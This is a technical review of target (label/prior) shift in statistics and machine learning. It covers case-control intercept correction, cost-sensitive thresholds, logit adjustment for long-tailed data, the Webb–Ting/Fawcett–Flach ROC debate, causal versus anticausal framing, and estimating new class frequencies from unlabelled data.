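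log-odds in the sample = α + log [k(1)/k(0)] + βx

This is another straight line with the same slope. A logistic regression with an intercept can represent it exactly, so with enough data the fitted slope approaches β, and only the intercept differs from its population value. Without an intercept, the model could adjust to the change only through its slopes. The result also depends on the logistic form. A probit model, which converts a straight line into a probability using the bell curve, does not have linear log-odds, so adding a constant to them would change more than its intercept.

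*Unconditional Logistic Regression for Large Strata*, a textbook chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), explains that a case-control study fixes the numbers of cases and controls in advance and then observes their exposures, so x is random given y. Logistic regression treats y as random given x, but it still gives valid slope estimates and standard errors for these studies. If we assume nothing about the distribution of exposures and estimate it together with the slopes, the slope estimates and their standard errors are the same as in ordinary logistic regression. Anderson noticed this in 1972 for categorical inputs, and Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, established it generally. Economists usually credit the intercept result to Manski and Lerman, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

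To recover the population intercept, King and Zeng subtract

log [(1 − τ)/τ × ȳ/(1 − ȳ)]

where τ is the share of events in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample. If we keep all 1,042 wars and an equal number of peaceful pairs, this comes to log(302,772/1,042), or 5.67. A pair with a 50% chance of war in the sample then has a 0.34% chance in the population, and a pair with a 90% chance has a 3% chance.

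The formula needs τ, which a case-control sample does not provide. Such a study can therefore estimate how much smoking multiplies the odds of cancer, but it needs outside information to estimate any one smoker's risk. For wars, this information is easy to get because researchers can count the total. Estimating τ from unlabelled data is a separate problem with its own methods.

### Two bell curves

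The two overlapping bell curves of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, centred at −1.5 for the negative class and 1.5 for the positive, show the change in the intercept. Let each have a variance of 0.5, and let the positive class grow from 50% to 80%. The log of the likelihood ratio is

[(x + 1.5)² − (x − 1.5)²] / (2 × 0.5) = 6x

With equal classes, the log-odds are therefore 6x. At 80% they are 6x + log(0.8/0.2), or 6x + 1.39.

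| x | Log-odds at 50% | Posterior at 50% | Log-odds at 80% | Posterior at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −3 | 5% | −1.61 | 17% |
| −0.23 | −1.39 | 20% | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 95% | 4.39 | 99% |

The best boundary, where the log-odds are zero, moves from 0 to −1.39/6, or about −0.23. In the new population, a classifier that keeps the old boundary is wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.3% for one that uses the new boundary.

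The log-odds are a straight line here because the two curves have the same variance. If the variances differed, the log-odds would also contain a term in x². A regression on x alone would then be misspecified, but one that included x² would still be correct, and its slopes would stay the same under target shift.

### When the slopes move too

A misspecified model can only approximate the true log-odds, and the best approximation depends on how common each class is. Suppose exposure to some chemical has three levels, 0, 1 and 2. Healthy people are split equally among the levels, and ill people are split 3:2:9. At any prevalence, going from level 0 to level 1 multiplies the odds of illness by 2/3, and going from level 1 to level 2 multiplies them by 4.5.

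A logistic regression with one slope has to use the same factor for both steps. With unlimited data, the fitted factor approaches 2 as the proportion of ill people approaches 0, and 1.73 as it approaches 1. The slope therefore changes even though the class-conditional distributions stay the same. If we fit this model to a case-control sample and correct the intercept, the slope still depends on the proportion of ill people in the sample.

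Manski and Lerman's method avoids this by multiplying each example's contribution to the log-likelihood, the quantity that the regression maximises, by its class weight w(y). In the equal sample of wars and peaceful pairs, a war has a weight of 0.007 and a peaceful pair a weight of 1.99. Under target shift w(y)p(x, y) = q(x, y), so a weighted average over the sample estimates the ordinary average over the population. This holds even if the model is wrong, so the weighted regression approaches the line that fits the population best.

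If the model is correct, weighting loses some information, though King and Zeng say the loss is not large. The usual formula also gives badly biased standard errors for a weighted regression. King and Zeng propose a remedy, and they prefer weighting in most cases where the population share is known because misspecification is so common in social science.

They also point out that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, even with thousands of observations. The error arises because the few observed events cover too little of the range of inputs at which events can happen, not because of sampling by outcome. Changing the intercept to match a new class prior does not correct the error, so they derive a separate adjustment.

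### Changed priors and changed costs

By 2001, machine learning researchers were often rebalancing their training data, and Elkan set out to work out what this did. For two classes, let b be the old share of positives, b′ the new share, and p the old posterior probability of the positive class. Elkan's formula for the new posterior is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

This is the two-class case of the general correction for target shift. Suppose a fraud detector trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate transactions gives a transaction a 95% chance of being fraudulent. If 1% of real transactions are fraudulent, the correct probability is 16%.

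Elkan's main subject was the cost of errors. If correct decisions cost nothing, predicting the positive class is the cheaper choice when

p/(1 − p) ≥ cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative

If correct decisions have costs too, we use the extra cost of each error over the correct decision for that class.

Now suppose instead that both errors cost the same but the class prior has changed. The odds are multiplied by w(1)/w(0), and we should predict the positive class when the new odds are at least 1. The two rules select exactly the same inputs if

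w(1)/w(0) = cost of a false negative / cost of a false positive

Suppose two doctors use a model fitted to a population in which 10% of people have an illness. The first works in that population and considers missing the illness nine times as bad as a false alarm, so this doctor should treat anyone with at least a 10% chance of being ill. The second considers the two errors equally bad but has moved to a population with a prevalence of 50%, where the odds of illness are nine times as high. Both should treat patients whom the model scores at 10% or more, but a patient with a score of exactly 10% has a 10% chance of being ill in the first population and a 50% chance in the second.

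Rebalancing relies on this equivalence. By Elkan's theorem, a learning method that uses a threshold of 0.5 will make cost-sensitive decisions if we multiply the number of negative examples by the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. For the first doctor, this ratio is 1/9. The decisions are then right, but the model's probabilities reflect the rebalanced class proportions rather than those of the real population.

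This matters when the costs vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It earns 2% of the transaction's value by approving a legitimate one and loses the full value by approving a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 transaction if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%, and a $100 transaction if it is above 15.5%. No single class ratio in the training data gives both thresholds, but a correct probability can be compared with either.

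Elkan therefore recommends training on the data as they are and calculating the best decision from the probabilities. He also doubts that rebalancing much changes how some methods learn. In naive Bayes, it changes only the stored class frequencies. It usually has little effect on how a decision tree grows, but it can greatly affect pruning. If one class is very common, pruning may leave a single node that always predicts that class.

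### Networks whose probabilities are wrong

Elkan's formula assumes true probabilities, which a neural network may not provide. Normally nobody can check whether it does, because the true posterior for a photograph is unknown. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the check possible by training one generative model per class on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. The models produce realistic images and give an exact p(x|y) for each, so Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior for the generated images.

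Classifiers trained on 50,000 of these images were 97% to 98% accurate, while the best possible accuracy was 99.8%. For ResNet-18, a standard network, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true posterior (zero for a perfect match) fell from 0.160 to 0.026 as the training set grew from 100 images to 40,000. For ViT-Base, which has a different design, it fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers made some classes more common than others. But these classes hardly overlap, so changing the prior has little effect, and the result may not hold for diseases that share symptoms.

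The correction can still be useful without the true posterior. If the classifier is calibrated in training, its corrected output is calibrated in deployment, though it may be less informative than the true posterior.

Adding a constant for each class may not be enough if the classifier is not calibrated. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network's probabilities were miscalibrated even with no shift. The paper's correction therefore both rescales and shifts the log-probabilities, using 19 fitted parameters.

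### Logit adjustment

Many image collections have a few classes with thousands of examples and a long tail of classes with only a few. A network trained on them can be accurate overall but seldom recognise the rare classes. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) aimed to minimise the balanced error, the average of the error rates for each class. This equals the ordinary error in a population where all classes are equally common, so the problem becomes target shift with a known new prior.

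A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Menon and colleagues' first method leaves the trained network alone and predicts the class with the highest value of

logit(y) − τ log p(y)

Here τ sets the strength of the adjustment (it is unrelated to King and Zeng's τ). With τ = 1, the adjustment is the exact correction for a target in which all classes are equally common. If the most common class is 100 times as common as the rarest, the rarest class's logit rises by log 100, or about 4.6, relative to that of the most common class. Menon and colleagues say that the τ = 1 version is not new, and cite King and Zeng among its earlier users. Other values of τ can compensate for poor calibration. An overconfident network's logits are too far apart, so it needs a larger adjustment.

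Their second method adds τ log p(y) to the logits during training and leaves it out when predicting. With τ = 1, the network's logits plus the added term are fitted to the training posterior, so the logits alone give the posterior under equal class priors. Subtracting log p(y) at prediction would therefore correct for the class priors twice. Menon and colleagues expect both methods to reach the same solution for a model like logistic regression, but a neural network may reach different ones. They compared the two methods on four long-tailed image datasets.

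| Balanced error (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| After training, τ = 1 | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| After training, best τ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| During training, τ = 1 | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from adjusting the network after training, which takes almost no computation. The results in the third row are somewhat optimistic because they use the best value of τ for each collection.

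*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes extending the method beyond equal classes by replacing the training prior with any desired prior, which amounts to adding log w(y) to each logit. *AdaPCLA* (2026) applies the two-class version to synthetic hospital records, adding the change in prior log-odds separately for each medical code. It cautions that correcting each code's frequency does not guarantee the right combinations of codes within a record.

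Later work has found limits to what the class prior can explain. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) varied τ, the strength of the adjustment during training. They found that τ = 1, the right value with unlimited data, did not give the best average recall on most of their benchmarks. They also found that networks fit rare classes worse than common ones in training and lose more accuracy on rare classes when tested on new images. On long-tailed ImageNet, an ordinary network's recall for the rarest classes on new images was nearly half its recall on training images. A network trained on five pictures of a bird has not learned much about p(x|y) for that bird, and changing the prior cannot make up for that.

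### Reweighting during training

Manski and Lerman's weights also aim at the new population, but they often fail to adjust a large network to it. A network that can fit every training example brings every term of its training loss close to zero, and multiplying such a term by 100 makes little difference. Byrd and Lipton, in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting affects a network early in training but that the effect fades as training continues. Two common techniques, L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, restored part of the effect. They considered this solution unsatisfactory because nobody knows how much regularisation corresponds to a given weight.

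Weighting the loss can still be useful early in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 and distinguish them from the rare digits by step 150, but it began to tell the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights, it made progress on all three distinctions together by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training with and without weights ends at the same solution, so the benefit depends on stopping early.

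Researchers still disagree about how much of the correction to make during training. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) argues that corrections applied after training may not perform as well as methods that deal with imbalance throughout. *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* (2026) presents reweighting as a complement to logit adjustment, because reweighting changes how the network learns. In Menon and colleagues' results, moving the adjustment into training reduced the error by about 2 points on CIFAR-100 and by less than 1 point on the other three datasets.

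Anyone who combines logit adjustment with example weighting has to avoid correcting for the same imbalance twice. Menon and colleagues prove that a loss still targets the balanced error if it adds log δ(y) to each logit during training and weights each example by δ(y)/p(y), for any positive numbers δ(y). If δ(y) = p(y), the weights are all 1 and the logit adjustment makes the whole correction, while if δ(y) = 1, the weights make all of it. If δ(y) is the square root of p(y), each makes half.

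The choice of deployment prior matters as much as the method. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six training losses for identifying cell types. Reweighting by class raised precision for rare types by 0.03 and recall by 0.05. Logit adjustment raised recall by a similar amount but had the lowest precision for rare types of all six, which the paper attributes mainly to a shifted threshold. This is expected because the method treats all cell types as equally common. If a type is as rare in the new samples as it was in training, there is no target shift to correct, and the adjustment makes its probability too high.

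## 2005 to 2013: the ROC dispute, the names and the causal reading

Sampling by outcome keeps the class-conditional distributions fixed because researchers pick examples without looking at the inputs, but nothing guarantees this when class frequencies change by themselves. By the early 2000s, however, machine learning researchers were recommending ROC curves partly on the grounds that the curves stay the same as classes become more or less common. That is true only if the true positive rate (sensitivity) and the false positive rate stay the same at every cutoff.

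Webb and Ting (2005) argued in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* that ROC analysis cannot be expected to predict performance accurately when class frequencies change if the class causally depends on some of the inputs, or if a class contains subclasses whose frequencies may change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005) replied in the same journal issue, in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, that these concerns apply mainly to problems in which the inputs cause the class. They said that the true and false positive rates may well stay the same if the class causes the inputs.

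### The golf example

Webb and Ting's example is a golfer who plays only on days with pleasant conditions and no other commitments. The label is whether the golfer plays.

Suppose that half of all days are pleasant, that the golfer is free on half of all days, and that the two are independent. The golfer then plays on 25% of days. A classifier that predicts golf on every pleasant day never misses a day of golf, so its true positive rate is 1. But it is wrong on pleasant days when the golfer is busy. These are a quarter of all days and a third of the days without golf, so its false positive rate is 0.33.

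Now suppose the golfer starts to play on 40% of days. This could happen because the weather improves, so that 80% of days are pleasant, or because the golfer retires and is free on 80% of days.

| | Original | Better weather | More free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant days | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Free days | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Days with golf | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
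| False positive rate | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Chance of golf on a pleasant day | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The class prior rises by the same amount in both cases, but the false positive rate doubles in one and halves in the other. Under target shift, the false positive rate would have stayed at 0.33, and the chance of golf on a pleasant day would have risen from 50% to 67%. Someone who knew the new class prior and applied the usual correction would therefore be wrong in both cases, in opposite directions.

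A classifier given the golfer's commitments as well as the weather would make no errors in any of these populations, so its ROC curve would stay perfect. Webb and Ting's objection matters for classifiers that make errors, as nearly all real ones do.

The golfer is not a special case. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) says that when the label is an effect of the input, p(x|y) generally does not stay the same as p(y) changes. To see why, suppose that p(y|x) stays fixed and p(x) changes. Applying Bayes' rule in both populations and dividing gives

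q(x|y) / p(x|y) = [q(x) / p(x)] / w(y)

for every input x at which class y is possible. The class-conditional distribution stays fixed only if all of these inputs become more or less common by the same factor, w(y). Days without golf come in three kinds (pleasant and busy, unpleasant and free, unpleasant and busy), and each would have to become 0.8 times as common. When the weather improves, pleasant busy days instead become 1.6 times as common and the other two kinds 0.4 times as common. In fact, as long as weather and commitments are independent, no change in their frequencies keeps the three kinds in their original proportions.

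### Classes that produce their inputs

Fawcett and Flach accepted all this for the golfer example, where the inputs determine the class. They called this an X→Y domain and contrasted it with a Y→X domain, where the class determines the probability of each input. In a Y→X domain, each class is a population with its own distribution of inputs, and the class prior changes when the two populations mix in new proportions.

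One of their examples is an infection that causes fever, coughing and weakness. As the infection spreads, more people have these symptoms, but unless the organism mutates, infected people should have them in the same proportions as before. Another is a factory that coats fluorescent tubes using heated vapour. An underheated element produces uneven coatings, which give abnormal test readings. As the elements age they underheat more often, so defective tubes become more common, but a defective tube looks the same as before.

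Webb and Ting had allowed an exception when a researcher samples each class separately. Fawcett and Flach replied that the same thing can happen naturally, as it does when an infection spreads or a factory's equipment ages.

These examples show that the assumption is plausible in some settings, but Fawcett and Flach gave no data on how often it holds. They acknowledged that equipment can fail in new ways and said it was impossible to know whether X→Y or Y→X domains are more common in machine learning.

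### The subclass problem

Fawcett and Flach agreed with Webb and Ting about subclasses. Their example is fraud on mobile phone accounts, which they treat as a Y→X domain. Legitimate users include business customers, teenagers and people who keep a phone only for emergencies, and fraudsters may also fall into groups. If one group grows faster than the others, the behaviour of the whole class changes, even if each group behaves as before.

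For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of careless fraudsters and 30% of careful ones, and the two groups are equally large. Its true positive rate is 0.60. Now suppose the number of fraudsters doubles. If all the new fraudsters are careless, three-quarters of fraudsters are careless and the rate rises to 0.75. If all the new ones are careful, it falls to 0.45. It stays at 0.60 only if both groups double.

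Target shift still holds in this example if we treat careless and careful fraud as two separate classes. But the training labels would then have to distinguish them, so someone would have to know in advance which groups matter.

González and colleagues use this kind of change, which they call local covariate shift, to show that a change in the class prior is not always target shift. However, the posterior stays fixed, as covariate shift requires, only if the growing group does not overlap with the other class. If some careless fraudsters make the same calls as some business customers, an increase in careless fraud makes those calls more likely to be fraudulent.

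### A shift with many names

In 2005, a change in class frequencies alone had no standard name. Webb and Ting wrote of "varying class distributions", and Moreno-Torres and colleagues found "change in class distribution" and "shifting priors" in later papers. Tasche (2024), in *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation*, credits "prior probability shift" to Storkey's 2009 book chapter, *When Training and Test Sets Are Different*. "Global drift" and "class-prior change" followed in 2012, and "target shift" in 2013. González and colleagues also list "class-distribution shift", "label shift", "prior shift" and "distribution drift". Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) prefer "prevalence shift" in *Causality matters in medical imaging*.

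The definitions differ too. Storkey's definition, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote it, assumes that a causal model of the form p(x|y)p(y) is valid and that p(y) changes. They themselves define the shift as one that "appears only in Y→X problems" and in which p(x|y) stays the same while p(y) changes.

*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* keeps the two equations in its definition but leaves out the causal condition. Any change in p(x) or p(y|x) then comes from the change in p(y). Causal knowledge is used there to help a researcher decide which kind of shift a problem has. Lipton and colleagues also define label shift by the equations alone, and mention diseases causing symptoms as their motivation. Tasche's 2024 definition requires only that the class-conditional distributions are equal.

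| Definition | Must the label cause the input? | Must p(y) change? | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storkey | Yes | Yes | p(x\|y), by implication |
| Moreno-Torres and colleagues, formal definition | Yes | Yes | p(x\|y) |
| Moreno-Torres and colleagues, conclusion | Not stated | Yes | p(y\|x) |
| *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* | No | Yes | p(x\|y) |
| Lipton and colleagues | No | Yes | p(x\|y) |
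| Tasche | No | No | p(x\|y) |

The causal condition excludes some problems that satisfy both equations, such as a case-control study of smoking and lung cancer. Smoking (X) causes cancer (Y), so the study does not fit the formal definition of Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Yet they also say that selection that depends only on the class "can potentially produce prior probability shift", without restricting this to Y→X problems. The correction for the posterior uses only the equations, so it works for a case-control study whether or not the study fits the definition.

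Applying the condition also requires people to agree on the direction of causation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues take their two types of problem from Fawcett and Flach, but classify credit card fraud as X→Y, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Fawcett and Flach had classified phone fraud as Y→X, because fraudsters and legitimate users behave differently. Under Moreno-Torres and colleagues' classification, an increase in card fraud can never be target shift, even if fraudsters behave the same way as before.

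Whether the definition requires p(y) to change is less important. Tasche's does not, so two identical populations are a special case of target shift. This is convenient for a method that estimates new class frequencies, since they may turn out to be the same as the old ones. A test for detecting a shift needs the stricter definition, in which p(y) must change. Tasche also assumes that every class occurs in both populations, which excludes González and colleagues' example of a digit classifier that later receives only 0s and 1s.

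The third row of the table looks like a slip. In their conclusion, Moreno-Torres and colleagues restate prior probability shift with p(y|x) fixed instead of p(x|y). The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* makes the same mistake, and calls p(y|x) the class-conditional distribution. Its example is a spam filter trained on email that is 50% spam and used where 10% of email is spam. If spam and other mail each look the same as before, a message with a 90% chance of being spam in training has a 50% chance in deployment. Someone who followed the textbook's definition literally would leave the probability at 90%.

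### A boundary that should not have moved

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also give an example in which covariate shift is supposed to move the optimal decision boundary. The training inputs follow the same overlapping bell curves as in their target shift example, centred at −1.5 and 1.5. In deployment, the curve at 1.5 moves to 0.5. They say p(y|x) stays the same but show a different optimal boundary.

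If all errors are equally bad, the best boundary between two classes is where the posterior crosses 50%, so that boundary cannot move while the posterior stays fixed.

With equally common classes, the log-odds in training are again 6x and the boundary is at 0. If the positive class moves to 0.5, the log-odds become 4x + 2 and the boundary moves to −0.5. The posterior also changes, rising from 50% to 88% at x = 0, for example. This is conditional shift, because the class frequencies are the same but the inputs within one class have moved.

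To make this example covariate shift, we would keep the log-odds at 6x and change only the overall distribution of inputs. The boundary would stay at 0, and the share of positives would fall from 50% to about 38%, because more of the inputs would lie where the negative class is more likely. Covariate shift can change the best boundary for a misspecified model, but a logistic regression on x would be correctly specified here.

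### Independence of cause and mechanism

Fawcett and Flach had examples of classes that produce their inputs, but no general argument for why p(x|y) should stay fixed in such cases. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues provided one in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). They consider a cause C that produces an effect E, with some random noise. The mechanism that turns C into E is described by p(E|C). They assume that this mechanism contains no information about p(C), and that a change in one is no reason to think the other has changed.

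For example, cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences in a process called splicing. Different species have different sequences, but their basic splicing machinery may be much the same. A model that predicts splicing from the sequence could then work in a new species.

The assumption does not hold in reverse, because p(E) and p(C|E) both depend on p(C) and on the mechanism. A change in p(C) or in the mechanism therefore usually changes both p(E) and p(C|E).

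Which conditional distribution we expect to stay fixed depends on whether the classifier's input is the cause or the effect. In causal prediction the input is the cause, so p(y|x) is the mechanism. If p(x) changes, we expect p(y|x) to stay the same, which is covariate shift. In anticausal prediction the label is the cause, so p(x|y) is the mechanism. If p(y) changes, we expect p(x|y) to stay the same, which is target shift.

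Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7. If people begin to write more 7s, their handwriting need not change. But the posterior for an untidy digit also depends on how common each digit is, so it changes when 7s become more common. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore suggest modelling p(x|y) first in anticausal problems and using Bayes' rule to get p(y|x).

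They also illustrate this with a numerical label, where X is Y plus some noise and both Y and the noise are uniformly distributed. Suppose Y lies between 0 and 2 and the noise lies between 0 and 0.5. The average input for a given label is always the label plus 0.25. An input of 1.2 must come from a label between 0.7 and 1.2, so the average label at that input is 0.95. If labels above 1 stop occurring, the same input must come from a label between 0.7 and 1, and the average falls to 0.85. The best prediction for that input therefore changes even though the noise is added in the same way.

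*Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) gives a similar example using weather stations. Altitude affects temperature through physical processes that should be much the same in Austria and Switzerland, although the countries' distributions of altitude differ. A model that predicts temperature from altitude may therefore transfer between them. A model that predicts a station's altitude from its temperature has to account for how common each altitude is in the country.

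### How much the independence assumption supports

Having no reason to expect a change in p(x|y) is weaker than knowing that it has not changed. A hospital could install a new scanner in the same month that flu arrives. The flu changes p(y) and the scanner changes p(x|y), even though the two events are independent. Target shift needs the further assumption that only p(y) changed. Schölkopf proposes a hypothesis close to this, that small changes usually do not affect all the mechanisms at once.

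If the label is the cause and the only new data are unlabelled inputs, Schölkopf and colleagues first try to work out whether p(y) or p(x|y) has changed, rather than assuming target shift. They offer "some rough ideas" for doing this, which depend on assumptions about the noise.

If the label is the effect and its frequency changes, they call the required assumption "not clear", because either p(x) or p(y|x) may have changed. The golfer example shows both possibilities for a classifier that sees only the weather. Better weather changes p(x) but leaves the chance of golf on a pleasant day at 50%, while more free time raises that chance to 80% without changing p(x).

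Schölkopf and colleagues looked for evidence in semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. Unlabelled inputs give information about p(x). In a causal problem, p(x) should contain no information about p(y|x), so the unlabelled inputs should not help. They might help in an anticausal problem.

The team reanalysed published results and sorted the datasets by the likely direction of causation. In regression, unlabelled inputs reduced the error on all seven datasets where the label was a cause of some of the inputs (p = 0.016), but did not significantly reduce it on nine causal datasets (p = 0.65). The classification results were similar, but one collection had only three causal datasets and the other had one.

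This is fairly weak evidence for target shift. The team classified the datasets by its own judgement, and a non-significant result on nine datasets does not show that unlabelled inputs are useless. The test is also indirect. Schölkopf later divided the principle into two claims: changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. Semi-supervised learning tests the second claim, whereas target shift depends on the first.

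### Target shift when the input is the cause

Many later authors kept the causal reading. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) says that in label shift the label causes the input, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls label shift a reasonable assumption when we believe this. This causal direction is a sensible reason to expect target shift, but it is too strict as a requirement.

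Suppose someone records the weather and whether the golfer plays each day, then deletes a random half of the days without golf. Golf now appears on 40% of the remaining days, as it did after the weather improved or the golfer retired. But this time the false positive rate stays at 0.33, and the chance of golf on a pleasant day rises to 67%, as the correction predicts. The weather still helps determine whether the golfer plays, so the label does not cause the input, but target shift holds.

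The direction of causation does not matter if selection depends only on the label, as in a case-control study. Castro and colleagues mention hospital admission, filtering by disease and class rebalancing as possible examples. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) includes a simulation in which the inputs cause the label and the label then determines who enters the sample. Fawcett and Flach had made the related point in 2005 that a researcher who samples each class separately can use ROC curves in either kind of domain.

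Selection can also break the target shift assumption in an anticausal problem. Castro and colleagues consider a melanoma classifier trained on skin images with biopsy results. The cancer causes the skin's appearance, but doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 lesions, 200 are melanomas, and 160 of these look suspicious, as do 980 of the 9,800 harmless lesions.

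The biopsied sample has 1,140 lesions, of which 14% are melanomas, compared with 2% of all lesions. Because the doctors selected on appearance, a suspicious lesion has a 14% chance of being melanoma in the full population too. Someone who assumed target shift would lower that probability to 2%, a seventh of the correct value.

### What the change of setting acts on

Even without selection, p(x|y) is not guaranteed to stay fixed when the label causes the input. Castro and colleagues distinguish prevalence shift from two other changes that can occur in anticausal problems and can alter p(x|y). In manifestation shift, the disease affects the body differently in the new population. In acquisition shift, the hospital uses a different scanner or protocol. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* similarly separates label shift from "presentation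 shift".

We can represent these changes by adding the setting to a causal diagram. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) does this with a shift variable that has an arrow to each variable sensitive to the change of setting. Castro and colleagues use a similar variable, D. p(x|y) stays fixed if the input is independent of D given the class.

| What changes | Direction | Does p(x\|y) stay fixed? | Example |
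|---|---|---|---|
| The label's frequency only | y → x | Yes | More infections, same symptoms |
| The label's frequency and how inputs arise | y → x | No | Flu arrives along with a new scanner |
| The input's frequency | x → y | Not usually | Better weather for the golfer |
| Another cause of the label | x → y | Not usually | More free time for the golfer |
| Selection by label | Either | Yes | Deleting half the days without golf |
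| Selection by input | Either | Not usually | Biopsies of suspicious lesions only |
| A common cause of both | Either | Not usually | An older group of patients |

The golfer's retirement is the least obvious case because it has no effect on the weather, and 50% of all days are pleasant both before and after it. Golf needs both free time and pleasant conditions, so a day without golf must lack at least one of them. Once the golfer is rarely busy, bad weather is usually the reason for a day without golf, and the share of those days that are pleasant falls from 33% to 17%. This is an example of collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become related when we look only at cases with a particular effect.

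A common cause can also change p(y) and p(x|y) together. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained mostly on prostate scans from younger men and then put into general clinical use. Cancer is more common in older men, so p(y) changes. The prostate's size and appearance also change with age, so scans within each class look different. This means p(x|y) changes even though the cancer still causes its appearance on the scan.

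### Finding the direction in real data

To decide whether an image causes its label, Castro and colleagues ask whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a skin image would not change a biopsy result, so predicting that result from the image is anticausal. The edit could influence a doctor who labels the lesion "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by looking at the image, so predicting the doctor's label is causal. The same photographs can therefore belong to either type of problem, depending on where their labels came from.

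Some labels are harder to classify. One example is a radiologist's report, which is based on the scan but may also draw on blood tests. Castro and colleagues also ask whether an expert's visual labels could be treated as the truth if they nearly always match the biopsy.

The accuracy of such labels matters for target shift even if the disease always looks the same. Suppose a radiologist labels scans by eye with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. As with the diagnostic test that had these rates, the share of positives who are ill falls from 90% to 50% when prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. If scans from ill and healthy people differ in any way the label doesn't capture, this changes the mix of scans labelled positive, and therefore p(x|y) for the labels the model learns from. The radiologist would still label any given scan the same way, so this is covariate shift.

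If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.99, the share of positive labels that come from ill people would fall only from 99% to 92%. Target shift would then be a much better approximation for the radiologist's labels, even though the scan still causes them.

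## 2002 to 2026: estimating the new class frequencies from unlabelled inputs

Correcting for a changed class prior requires the new class frequencies, which are often not yet known. A hospital can run a classifier on this week's X-rays immediately, but it may take weeks to confirm which patients had pneumonia. Under target shift, the unlabelled X-rays can be enough to estimate the new frequencies, because a change in the class prior changes the mix of inputs in a predictable way.

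### A mixture with unknown proportions

Recall that the new input distribution is a mixture of the old class-conditional distributions:

q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x|y)

We can learn p(x|y) from the labelled training data and q(x) from the unlabelled deployment data, so only the proportions q(y) are unknown.

To see when there is a single answer, suppose that two sets of class frequencies, q(y) and q′(y), would produce the same distribution of inputs. Subtracting one mixture from the other gives

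Σ [q(y) − q′(y)] p(x|y) = 0 at every x

If the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, every difference must be zero, so the two sets are the same. The class frequencies are then identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, state this as a lemma and show that without linear independence there can be several answers, as there were for the class whose inputs were an equal mixture of two others. For continuous inputs the lemma needs a slightly stronger condition, because changing the densities at a few isolated points could make linearly dependent distributions technically independent without affecting the data.

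The same equation holds if we replace x with any summary z computed from it. The shift doesn't change the distribution of x within each class, so it doesn't change the distribution of z within each class either, and q(z) = Σ q(y) p(z|y). This matters in practice because we can easily count how often a classifier predicts pneumonia, but we can't estimate the distribution of million-pixel X-rays. The distributions p(z|y) must still be linearly independent across classes, and with a crude summary they may not be. The main methods differ mostly in whether they use the classifier's predicted label or its full list of class probabilities as the summary.

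### From screening tests to the confusion matrix

With two classes and a yes-or-no test, the mixture equation is

share positive = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since Gart and Buck in 1966, and it is now named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. For the test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, 18% positive results give a prevalence of (0.18 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 10%, which is correct.

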